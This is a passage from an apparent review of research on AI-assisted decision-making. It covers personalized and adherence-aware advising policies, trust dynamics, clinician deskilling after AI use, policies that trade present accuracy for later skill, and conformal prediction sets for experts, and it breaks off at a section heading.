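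The second experiment had 526 participants. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the personalized policy showed overreliers advice only when the AI was certain. It always showed advice to the other users, usually from the start, because they could check a wrong suggestion and use it to find the right answer faster. The table gives people's average score minus the AI's own score, in percentage points.

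| Policy | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| The policy meant for the other type | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice from the start on every question | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random choice of help | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the personalized policy than with any of the alternatives. The policies did not differ significantly for the other participants or for all participants combined.

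The benefit to overreliers depends partly on an unrealistic assumption. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so the policy hid every wrong recommendation from this group after the probes. A real model is sometimes confident when it is wrong. Probes would also be hard to use in a hospital because, as Swaroop and colleagues note, doctors would recognize a fake patient.

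The table also suggests that the system may not have needed to tell the two types apart. In the second row, the "others" received the overreliers' policy, which hid uncertain advice. They scored at least as well as with their own policy and were significantly faster, taking 40 seconds per question instead of 51. Hiding uncertain advice from everyone might therefore have worked as well as personalizing, and it would have required no probes.

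Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the personalized policy suited these participants badly because it started before they had learned to check the AI's suggestions. In the first experiment, people saw randomly chosen help for ten minutes. Those who were not overreliers learned to check the suggestions, and they followed 22% of the AI's wrong advice in the second half of the session. In the second experiment, the personalized policy began earlier, and similar people then followed 41% of wrong advice, compared with 18% among those who kept getting random help.

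If this explanation is right, the help people see early on changes how they use help later. A bandit like Modiste does not account for this effect, because it evaluates each choice only by the decision that immediately follows. Swaroop and colleagues propose including the help a person has already seen in the system's model of that person, or using reinforcement learning to plan over the whole session. They warn that the more complex model could be hard to learn from noisy human behavior.

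## Planning advice over a sequence of decisions

Planning help over a whole session, as Swaroop and colleagues propose, requires a model in which each decision affects the next. In many treatments, for example, a doctor who starts a drug today may have to change the dose tomorrow. A plan that would be best if followed in full can be bad advice for a doctor who follows only some of a system's recommendations, because carrying out part of the plan may be worse than ignoring it.

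### A plan that needs two steps

Suppose a doctor's usual treatment has a payoff of 3. A new drug has a payoff of 6, but only if the doctor starts it today and changes the dose tomorrow. Starting the drug without changing the dose has a payoff of 0. A safer treatment takes one step and has a payoff of 4. If the doctor follows every recommendation, the system should recommend the new drug.

Suppose the doctor follows each recommendation half the time and otherwise acts out of habit. If the system recommends the new drug, there is a 50% chance that the doctor never starts it (payoff 3), a 25% chance that they complete both steps (payoff 6) and a 25% chance that they complete only the first (payoff 0). The average payoff is 3.0, the same as with no advice. Recommending the safer treatment gives an average of 3.5.

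If θ is the chance that the doctor follows any one recommendation, the average payoffs are

- new drug: 6θ² + 3(1 − θ)
- safer treatment: 4θ + 3(1 − θ)

| Chance of following each recommendation | Recommend the new drug | Recommend the safer treatment | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.63 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 4.44 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

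The new drug is the better recommendation only if θ is above two-thirds. If θ is below one half, recommending it is worse than saying nothing.

### The general model

Researchers describe problems like this as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states (such as a patient's possible conditions), the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

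Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, add a person who follows the recommended policy with probability θ, the *adherence level*, and otherwise acts out of habit:

actual behavior = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habit.

Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The value of being in state s is then

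V(s) = θ × (the largest Q(s, a)) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, habit),

and the best recommendation is the action with the largest Q. In the drug example, starting the drug leads to a state worth 6θ, because the doctor changes the dose with probability θ. The system should recommend the drug only if 6θ is more than 4.

Adherence therefore affects which action to recommend only when today's action affects later steps. If today's action has no effect on tomorrow's patient, a lower θ reduces the benefit of advice but doesn't change the recommendation.

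Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that assumes full adherence does worse than habit alone by an arbitrarily large margin. In one example, it does worse unless the person follows more than 95% of recommendations. Advice adjusted for adherence never does worse than habit, and its results never get worse as θ rises. The best recommendations change in jumps as θ changes, such as the one at two-thirds in the drug example. Above some level of adherence, the ordinary best plan is also the best advice.

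The losses were smaller in two numerical examples. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, the ordinary best plan is also the best advice when θ is at least 0.88. At lower values of θ, recommending that plan loses up to 13.3% of the achievable return. If the operator's habit is to repair the machine once it breaks, the largest loss is 4.0%.

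The second example is about choosing drug doses for a patient whose condition can worsen until they die. The ordinary best plan is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the rest. Recommending this plan loses up to 6.5% if the doctor would otherwise always give a low dose, about 1% for a medium dose, and almost nothing for a high dose. A system therefore needs to account for what people do when they ignore its advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

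### What the adherence level leaves out

A hospital will rarely know θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if it knows only a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best worst-case result. But this plan can do much worse than the best one if θ turns out to be higher. For example, if θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the system should recommend the safer treatment, which guarantees an average of at least 3.5. If θ is actually 0.9, that recommendation gives an average of 3.9, while recommending the new drug would have given 5.16.

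An average adherence level can also be misleading. Suppose half of the doctors follow every recommendation and the other half follow none. The hospital still measures an adherence level of 50%, but recommending the new drug now gives an average of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the safer treatment, because no doctor stops halfway. The paper's proof for random adherence assumes that whether a doctor follows one recommendation is independent of whether they follow the next, and the paper does not resolve the case where the two are related.

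The model also assumes that the system knows the true odds and rewards. A doctor who rejects advice because of something the system cannot see would appear to be acting out of habit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a real case at Alibaba's warehouses, where workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended. The algorithm had ignored that some items can be folded or compressed, so following its recommendations more often would have made those decisions worse.

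### Learning when to stay silent

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the system stay silent at any step. They call this action "defer", but the person makes every decision, unlike in learning to defer. Adherence can vary with the state and the recommendation, and the system learns adherence from experience.

Withholding advice can be useful even when giving it carries no penalty. In this model, adherence is the total chance that the person takes the recommended action. If a doctor would choose the recommended treatment 80% of the time without advice but only 70% of the time with it, the system should withhold the advice.

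Their first algorithm, UCB-AD, starts out knowing the decision process and the person's habits, but not the adherence levels. It works in rounds, each covering a full sequence of decisions, such as one game:

1. Assume at first that the person follows all advice.
2. Calculate the best advising policy under the current assumption.
3. Use that policy for one round and record which recommendations the person follows.
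4. Lower the assumed adherence levels toward the observed ones, but keep them at the high end of what the data allow.
5. Return to step 2.

The high estimates encourage exploration, much as the bonus in Modiste's linear version does. This is sound because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable reward, so overestimating adherence means overestimating that reward.

With high probability, the number of rounds in which the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε is at most on the order of

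H²S²A/ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a round, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A comparable general-purpose method has H³ in place of H². Even the better bound is far too large to be reassuring for one person. For a game with 20 steps, 140 states and three actions, the expression comes to about 24 million rounds at ε = 1, before constants and logarithms.

The second algorithm, RFE-β, starts with no information about the process or the person. It first gives whatever advice will most reduce the uncertainty in its estimates, until they are accurate enough. It then calculates a policy that subtracts β from the reward each time the system gives advice. Under this policy, the system gives advice only where good advice from then on would add at least β to the reward, compared with giving no more advice. In the drug example with θ = 0.5, recommending the safer treatment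 adds 0.5, so the system should give no advice if β is above 0.5.

A user who finds β hard to choose can instead limit the average number of recommendations per round. The same exploration data can be used for any value of β or any limit.

No people took part in the tests. The main one used a version of the video game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player went after the nearest stars and another focused on avoiding walls. Both followed advice to climb two cells at once 70% of the time and other advice 90% of the time. UCB-AD had smaller losses while learning than a leading general-purpose algorithm. With β at 0.3, RFE-β rarely gave advice where a player was already competent, which was in the opening stretch of stars for the first player and among the walls for the second.

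The researchers trained the algorithms on 800,000 games with the star-chaser and 200,000 with the cautious player, whose habits and adherence never changed. They also tested the algorithms in a driving game, again with a simulated human. UCB-AD found a near-optimal policy early in that game, but the researchers had given it the odds of meeting each kind of obstacle.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) had already used planning to decide when to hand a decision to a human expert. At each step, the method estimates whether handing over now would improve the outcome more than waiting until the next step. The comparison matters when the expert's time is costly, but the method does not address whether an expert would follow advice.

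### When advice changes adherence

The weakest assumption in these models is that adherence is fixed, since trust can change with experience and with how often people see advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that adherence can change, but suspect that planning for how each recommendation affects it would be too hard to compute in complex problems. They suggest tracking it from recent behavior instead. But when the advice matches what the person usually does, their action does not show whether they followed it. A system that responds to low adherence by recommending the person's usual action may therefore never detect that adherence has recovered.

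Several newer models include the effect of past advice. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that tells construction workers when to rest or drink water. A worker follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust. Trust rises if the system makes a recommendation and the worker's health is then poor, or if it makes none and their health is then good. Otherwise trust falls. A recommendation that works can therefore lower trust, because a worker who rests and feels fine may conclude that it was unnecessary.

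Suppose a worker's health is 0.2 below normal and their trust is 50%. In the researchers' simulation, this health loss shrinks to 0.14 at the next step if the worker takes a break and grows to 0.24 if not. If health and productivity are weighted equally and a break reduces productivity by 0.2, the expected total loss over that step is 0.145 with a recommendation and 0.120 without one. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore makes no recommendation. But if the worker never takes a break, the health loss reaches 0.50 after five steps.

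The researchers used simulated workers to compare a policy that plans two steps ahead with one trained by reinforcement learning over 30 steps. For many types of worker, the two-step policy gave no advice at first, while the 30-step policy recommended breaks early. The 30-step policy often did better overall for these workers. For one type, its early recommendations initially led to lower trust and health than the two-step policy did, but it later overtook the two-step policy. For other types, the two-step policy was competitive and sometimes better. The researchers leave tests with real workers to future work.

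Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, separate the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of following it. Their model is for health apps, and gives each patient an engagement level x that changes from day to day:

next x = a × x + b (if the app recommends something) + c (if the patient does it) + noise.

The chance that the patient follows a recommendation rises with x. Suppose a patient is at x = 0 today, where they follow half of all recommendations, and that b is −0.4 and c is 0.6. Without noise, the chance that they follow the next recommendation is 40% if they ignore today's, 55% if they follow it and 50% if the app makes no recommendation today.

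The researchers chose realistic values by fitting the model to a trial in which 16 people received randomly timed prompts at work to stand up or take a short walk. The estimates were considerably uncertain, but they suggested that prompts were a burden and that acting on them raised later engagement. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) instead assumes that following a recommendation makes a patient temporarily less likely to follow the next. A planner that uses the wrong assumption could ask for too much or too little early on.

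Pulick and colleagues then simulated 100 patients to test UCB-BOLD, an algorithm that learns each patient's values and plans ahead. It could also send a motivating message with no direct health benefit. In some settings, a method that considered only the immediate result worked well for up to about half of the patients. Planning had the largest advantage among the patients for whom each method did worst. For the half of patients each method served worst, UCB-BOLD's shortfall from the best possible policy was 13% as large as a random policy's, compared with 37% for the next-best method. The simulation favored UCB-BOLD because the patients behaved exactly as it assumed and it could observe their engagement directly, which the trial had not measured.

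Other studies with people cover only parts of the problem. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated a changing, hidden trust state from the behavior of 16 people in an online experiment. It estimated a 94% chance that a participant started with low trust, perhaps partly because participants had seen failures in practice trials. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used earlier players' data to find a useful tip for a game about assigning kitchen tasks. A controlled experiment supported the approach, but a fixed tip is much simpler than a policy that responds to which advice a person has followed so far.

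In Alibaba warehouses, researchers changed the recommended box size for orders in which workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling the algorithm. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This evidence from real work supports adjusting advice to how people will respond, but each order was a separate decision, so the result cannot show whether planning several steps ahead would help.

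## Accurate decisions now or greater skill later

Advice can affect a doctor's skill as well as the decision at hand. A radiologist who copies a model's answer on a difficult film will probably get that film right, but loses the practice of working it out. When the model is unavailable, the radiologist may read such films no better than before, or worse. A hospital that judges its advising policy only by the accuracy of assisted decisions will not account for this loss.

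### Skill after the AI is switched off

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because of a trial, the software was used only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

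Other things changed over the same months. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, named the heavier workload as a possible alternative explanation (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjusting for age and sex may not have fully accounted for those differences.

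With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. Either their own searching had worsened by more than the software could offset, or something else about the patients or the work had changed.

Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, which would be easier to reverse. Withholding help some of the time also may not prevent such a decline, since the software was off for nearly half of the later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study and treats it as an early signal.

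Randomized experiments give clearer evidence about cause, but they cover much shorter periods and simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them could ask an AI assistant for the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had been using the assistant did worse and gave up on more problems, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

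Another experiment found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse on later questions they answered without it, and less-educated participants did slightly better. But the questions were about that same problem, so they could test what people remembered of it but not whether people could solve a new one.

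How people use the help may explain part of the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when requests cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the second result does not prove that the help caused the worse performance.

### Rewarding later skill

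An advising policy can include later skill in its objective. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a task about exercise. Participants read about a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible, and chose the better of two sets of exercises. The answer turned on one of four concepts: the person's goal, a medical condition, safety, or how intensely they could exercise. For each question, the system chose one of four forms of help:

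- no help
- an explanation only, such as the fact that Pilates improves flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on demand

The researchers scripted the AI to recommend the wrong set on about a quarter of the questions. On those questions, its explanation still stated a true fact, but the fact did not determine the answer.

The policy chose the help by looking up the current state, which combined the question's concept with four yes-or-no facts: whether the AI was right, whether the person had answered more than 60% of earlier questions on that concept correctly, whether they had done well on three opening questions, and whether they were high in *need for cognition*. This personality trait, measured here with four survey questions, is how inclined someone is to think hard when they do not have to. With four concepts, there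 were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

The reward for each choice of help was

(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × later unaided accuracy,

where λ is the weight on learning. Suppose one form of help gives 80% accuracy now and 60% later, and another gives 74% now and 68% later. The first has the higher reward if λ is below 0.43, and the second if it is above.

To collect training data, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Participants got randomly chosen help on 24 of these and none on the other nine, which tested what they knew at the start, in the middle and at the end. Within each half of the session, a participant always got the same form of help with a given concept, so the next test question on that concept could measure what they had learned from that help.

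The researchers then used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records instead of experimenting on people during use. Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from giving help a in state s. It goes through the records repeatedly and adjusts each estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [reward + γ × (the largest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)].

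Here η is the size of the adjustment, and γ is the weight on what happens after this question. For the accuracy policy, the researchers set both λ and γ to zero. Each estimate then settles near the average accuracy people achieved with that help in that state, so the policy does no planning. For the learning policy, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

The accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and gave no help when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, it sometimes offered the on-demand button instead of no help. The button made little difference because these people clicked it only 21% of the time in the training data, compared with 52% for the others. The learning policy withheld help less often. For people low in need for cognition, it favored explanations without recommendations, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

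### Two tests with new people

In the first test, 316 people answered 21 questions with help from the accuracy policy, the learning policy, or a system that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. They also answered six questions without help before and after. In the second test, 964 people answered 15 questions with help and nine test questions before and after. This test added three systems: one that always showed only an explanation, one that chose help at random, and a combined policy with λ at 0.5.

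| Comparison | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against always showing a recommendation and explanation | Accuracy policy better for both groups | Accuracy policy better for both groups |
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against learning policy | Accuracy policy better for people high in need for cognition | Accuracy policy better for both groups |
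| Later unaided accuracy: learning policy against accuracy policy | Learning policy better for people low in need for cognition | No significant difference |
| Later unaided accuracy: learning policy against always showing a recommendation and explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The accuracy policy also did better than random help and explanations alone in the second test, so its success did not come merely from varying the help. Some groups using the policy achieved complementarity, meaning they were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone. In the first test, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

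The evidence that the learning policy taught people is much weaker. People learned more with it than with the accuracy policy in only one test, and only in one group. That group learned about as much when the system always showed a recommendation and explanation. The accuracy policy may therefore have taught these people less than usual, perhaps because it so often gave them no information.

The combined policy did not differ significantly from the accuracy policy on present accuracy or from the learning policy on later accuracy. This is weak evidence that one policy can serve both aims, because no policy clearly improved learning in the second test.

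### Knowing when the AI is wrong

Like Swaroop and colleagues, the researchers gave their policy perfect information about when the AI was wrong, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. When there are only two possible answers, a system with this information could simply recommend the other answer whenever the AI is wrong.

A real system would have to guess which advice is wrong from something like the AI's confidence, and its mistakes could remove the whole gain. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. People are right 60% of the time alone, 85% when they see right advice and 35% when they see wrong advice. Always showing the advice gives 72.5% accuracy. Hiding all the wrong advice and none of the right advice raises it to 78.75%. If the system detects only 60% of the wrong advice and also hides 20% of the right advice, accuracy falls back to 72.5%.

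The accuracy result therefore shows that people do better when wrong advice is removed, and that Q-learning can discover this from records. It does not show that a working system could beat always-on advice by as much, or at all. The complementarity result in the first test has the same limitation. The learning policy depended less on knowing whether the AI was right, because its choices were much the same either way. A true fact about exercise could still teach people something even if it was irrelevant.

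### Why learning is hard to optimize

The training data contained less evidence about learning than about accuracy. Every assisted question gave immediate evidence about accuracy, but learning was measured by a single test question after a participant had answered four questions on a concept with one form of help. Someone who had learned nothing could guess the test answer correctly half the time. The 142 participants gave 852 test answers, or about 200 for each form of help. That is roughly enough data to detect a difference of 13 percentage points between two forms of help across all states together, but far too little to find out which form teaches best in each of 64 states.

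The available forms of help may also have been too similar in what they taught. In the second test, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (p = 0.04). But they also followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often, apparently because they thought about the misleading explanations and found them convincing. People high in need for cognition learned roughly the same amount under every policy, perhaps because they were already thinking hard.

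Buçinca and colleagues suggest further reasons. The explanations gave facts about exercise, while many questions required weighing one need against another. In the second test, the longer assessment of learning left fewer questions for practice, which may also have worked against it.

Learning is easier to improve with better material and more data, both of which Schmucker and colleagues had in their tutoring study. A hospital is unlikely to have either for a rare diagnosis.

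Newer work looks for assistance that also teaches. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes a method for tasks in which a person and a machine share control, such as performance driving. The method estimates what a student is ready to learn without requiring a model of how assistance changes learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tried feedback that prompts people to notice how they are using an AI assistant. It suggests that people may preserve their learning if they rely on the AI for fewer answers, but that making them more skilled than people who never had AI is a further challenge.

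### Choosing which evidence a doctor sees

A system can also teach by choosing the evidence a person considers, without recommending an answer. Noti and Chen had already seen signs of learning in their pretrial-risk experiment. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory of such learning. In it, an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor orders for each patient, and the doctor interprets the results and predicts the patient's risk.

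The true risk is a weighted sum of the test results, plus a constant. Let a be the true weight of a test and h the weight the doctor gives it. The results are independent of each other and measured on a common scale. If the doctor has the constant right, the average squared error is the sum of

- a² for each test the doctor does not see
- (a − h)² for each test the doctor sees

Seeing a test therefore helps if a² is greater than (a − h)². For a test with a positive true weight, h must lie between zero and twice that weight. A doctor who gives the test more than twice its true weight, or who reads it backwards, does better without it.

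In the paper's example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor weights them at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15.

| Tests the doctor sees | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1400 |
| Test 1 | 0.3000 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 |
| All three | 0.2525 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should leave out test 1, although it is the most informative. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the doctor always sees all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If the doctor sees only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later patient. Over three or more patients, showing all three tests gives a lower total error.

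### Patience and the speed of learning

Most people learn more slowly than that, and early mistakes may matter more than later ones. Noti and colleagues therefore weight each patient δ times as much as the one before, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is uncertain how long the doctor will use the system, δ can also represent the chance that there will be another patient.

In their second example, the doctor can see only one test per patient. The informative test has a true weight of 1, but the doctor starts with a weight of −0.5, reading it backwards. The familiar test has a true weight of 0.4, and the doctor starts at 0.75. Each time the doctor uses a test, the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one shrinks to a fraction w of its previous size, so a small w means fast learning.

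For the first patient, the error is 2.41 with the informative test and 1.12 with the familiar one. As the doctor learns, these errors fall toward 0.16 and 1. Teaching pays if δ is at least

(D − I) / (D − w²I).

I is the informative test's advantage once the doctor has learned both tests, and D is how much worse the doctor misreads it at first than the other test. Here I = 1² − 0.4² = 0.84, and D = 1.5² − 0.35² = 2.13. If D were no greater than I, the informative test would be the better choice even for the first patient.

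| Share of the gap left after each use (w) | Lowest patience at which teaching pays (δ) | Patients needed if all count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 13 |

An algorithm with δ = 0.8 should therefore teach the informative test to a doctor who closes half the gap with each use, but not to one who closes only a tenth of it.

In this theory, choosing some fixed set of tests every time is always among the best plans. The algorithm does not need to start with familiar tests and introduce harder ones later, because using a familiar test does not prepare the doctor for an informative one, and waiting only delays the benefit. To find the set, the algorithm can calculate each test's long-run value separately and choose the tests with the highest positive values, up to the number allowed. If it gives more weight to future decisions, or if the doctor learns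 faster, it chooses tests that are at least as informative. With enough weight on the future, it chooses the most informative ones.

These results assume that the algorithm knows the doctor's starting weights and speed of learning, although small mistakes in these matter only if they change the ranking of the tests. They also assume that the doctor's understanding of a test never gets worse, however long the test goes unused. The theory therefore covers people who fail to gain a skill, but not those who lose one they already had, as the doctors in the colonoscopy study may have done.

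### When test results are related

Real test results are often correlated. A patient with pneumonia is likely to have both a shadow on the X-ray and low blood oxygen. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, June 2026) showed that when results are correlated, an unchanging plan can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best one.

In the model, the doctor uses the test results they see to estimate the ones they don't. A doctor who sees the X-ray can guess the patient's oxygen level, but still has to know how much that level matters. The doctor learns this only by seeing the oxygen test.

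Suppose two tests each have a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the doctor initially gives both a weight of zero. If the algorithm always shows the first test, the doctor learns its weight but not the second test's, and the average squared error settles at 1. If the algorithm alternates between the tests until the doctor has learned both weights, the error falls to 0.36, even though the doctor still sees only one test per patient.

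For two equally important tests like these, Guan and colleagues calculate exactly when alternating is better. If the gap between the doctor's weight and the true weight shrinks by about 9% with each use and δ is 0.99, alternating is better when the correlation is above 0.23. At δ = 0.9, the correlation must be above 0.62, because a lower δ gives less weight to future gains from the doctor's learning.

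The proof that unchanging plans can do arbitrarily badly uses a test that the doctor badly misreads at first but understands after one use. An unchanging plan must either never show this test, which leaves the misunderstanding uncorrected, or show it for every patient in place of a more useful one. A flexible plan shows it once, then switches to the more useful one. The unchanging plan's total error, divided by the best plan's, is at least a constant times δ/(1 − δ). The value of δ/(1 − δ) is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The constant depends on the correlations and on how many tests the doctor can see.

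The best plan varies the tests at first and eventually settles on one set. Finding it is computationally hard when there are many tests, but the researchers found good approximations for small problems. In simulations with two tests and δ at 0.99, the best plan had 93% of the error of the best unchanging plan when the correlation between the tests was 0.5, and 53% when it was 0.99. Typical losses from an unchanging plan are therefore much smaller than the theorem allows, unless the tests largely measure the same thing.

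The result also depends on how people learn. A doctor who sees only X-rays and each patient's outcome may learn to give the X-ray extra weight because it also signals low oxygen. In the example with two tests, giving the first a weight of 1.8 would reduce the error to 0.36, even if the doctor never saw the second. Guan and colleagues leave this kind of indirect learning to future work, and no experiment with people has tested either theory.

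### Who should set the weight on learning

No algorithm can find a correct value for λ or δ in the data. In Noti and colleagues' theory, whoever deploys the system chooses the patience. Buçinca and colleagues argue that the people who use a system should set its objectives, rather than have managers impose them. They also warn that employers could discriminate using the personal data behind such a policy, including a worker's skill or need for cognition.

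*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how actively to involve its workers in tasks that AI can often do better. The firm needs skilled people for the cases where AI fails, but workers can take their skills to another employer. Because the firm pays for their learning without receiving all of the benefit, it has a reason to give learning less weight than its workers would want.

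Workers may not know which kind of help teaches them most. In Buçinca and colleagues' second test, people high in need for cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, although their test scores did not differ significantly between the two. A doctor choosing how much weight to give learning over accuracy would need regular tests without AI to see how that choice affected their skill.

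A policy designed to teach doctors may lead to a worse decision for one patient in order to benefit later ones. Suppose that reading one film without AI raises a doctor's chance of an error on that film by 6 percentage points, but raises the doctor's unaided accuracy by 0.1 percentage points from then on. This prevents more errors than it causes only if the doctor later reads more than 60 films without AI. As AI improves, withholding its advice leads to more errors, and doctors may have fewer films to read without it. Noti and colleagues suggest that in an emergency it may be best to work with the doctor's current abilities.

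A hospital can avoid part of this conflict by having doctors practice on old films with known diagnoses. Withholding the AI's advice on these films can teach them without putting current patients at risk, though the practice still takes up their time.

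## Restricting experts to a set of candidate answers

In most of the designs described so far, the doctor can reject the AI's advice, so the results depend partly on how well the doctor judges when to trust it. Another kind of system avoids relying on that judgment by having an AI model narrow the possible answers to a short list, called the prediction set, from which the doctor must choose.

Restricting experts to a set of candidate answers can help only if there are at least three possible answers. If the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, a set with one answer makes the decision for the doctor, and a set with both leaves the doctor's choice unrestricted. Suppose instead that the doctor must decide which of several illnesses explains a patient's shortness of breath.

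### From model scores to a prediction set

A typical classifier gives each illness a probability, but these probabilities are often unreliable. *Conformal prediction* uses them to build a set that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, however inaccurate they are. It needs calibration data, which are past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. For a rate of 90% and n calibration cases, the method has three steps:

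1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability the model gave to the true answer from 1. The result is a score, which is high when the model was far off.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new patient, include every illness whose own score, 1 minus its probability, does not exceed the threshold.

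With 19 calibration patients, the threshold is the 18th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every illness with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 12% for a blood clot and 8% for asthma, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives another patient 93% for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the score of the new patient's true illness is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of falling at or below the threshold. In general, for a permitted error rate α, the chance that the set contains the true answer lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as long as no two scores are equal.

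Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people often misread this guarantee as a promise about the patient in front of them, when it holds only on average across patients. If 90% of patients have common conditions, sets that contain the true illness for 94% of those patients and 54% of the rest still meet a 90% target. The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients, for example because the hospital has begun to serve a different population.

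### Making the expert choose from the set

Under the strict design, the doctor cannot be right if the set omits the true answer. A lower threshold makes this more common but also leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 70% of patients, and the AI's top answer is right for 78%. If 95% of sets contain the true answer, and the doctor picks it from 85% of those sets, the doctor is right for 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, of patients. The other rows of the table show how the result might change with the length of the sets.

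| Sets | Contain the true answer | Doctor then picks it | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top answer only | 78% | 100% | 78% |
| Very short | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| Short | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Long | 99% | 76% | 75% |
| Every possible answer | 100% | 70% | 70% |

When sets contain the truth 95% of the time, the doctor has to pick correctly from more than 82% of those sets to beat the AI. The difficulty depends on both the doctor and the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes. An expert who always recognizes the true answer in a set would be right 95% of the time, regardless of set size. Someone who guessed at random from sets of two would be right 47.5% of the time.

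### Finding the threshold from people's choices

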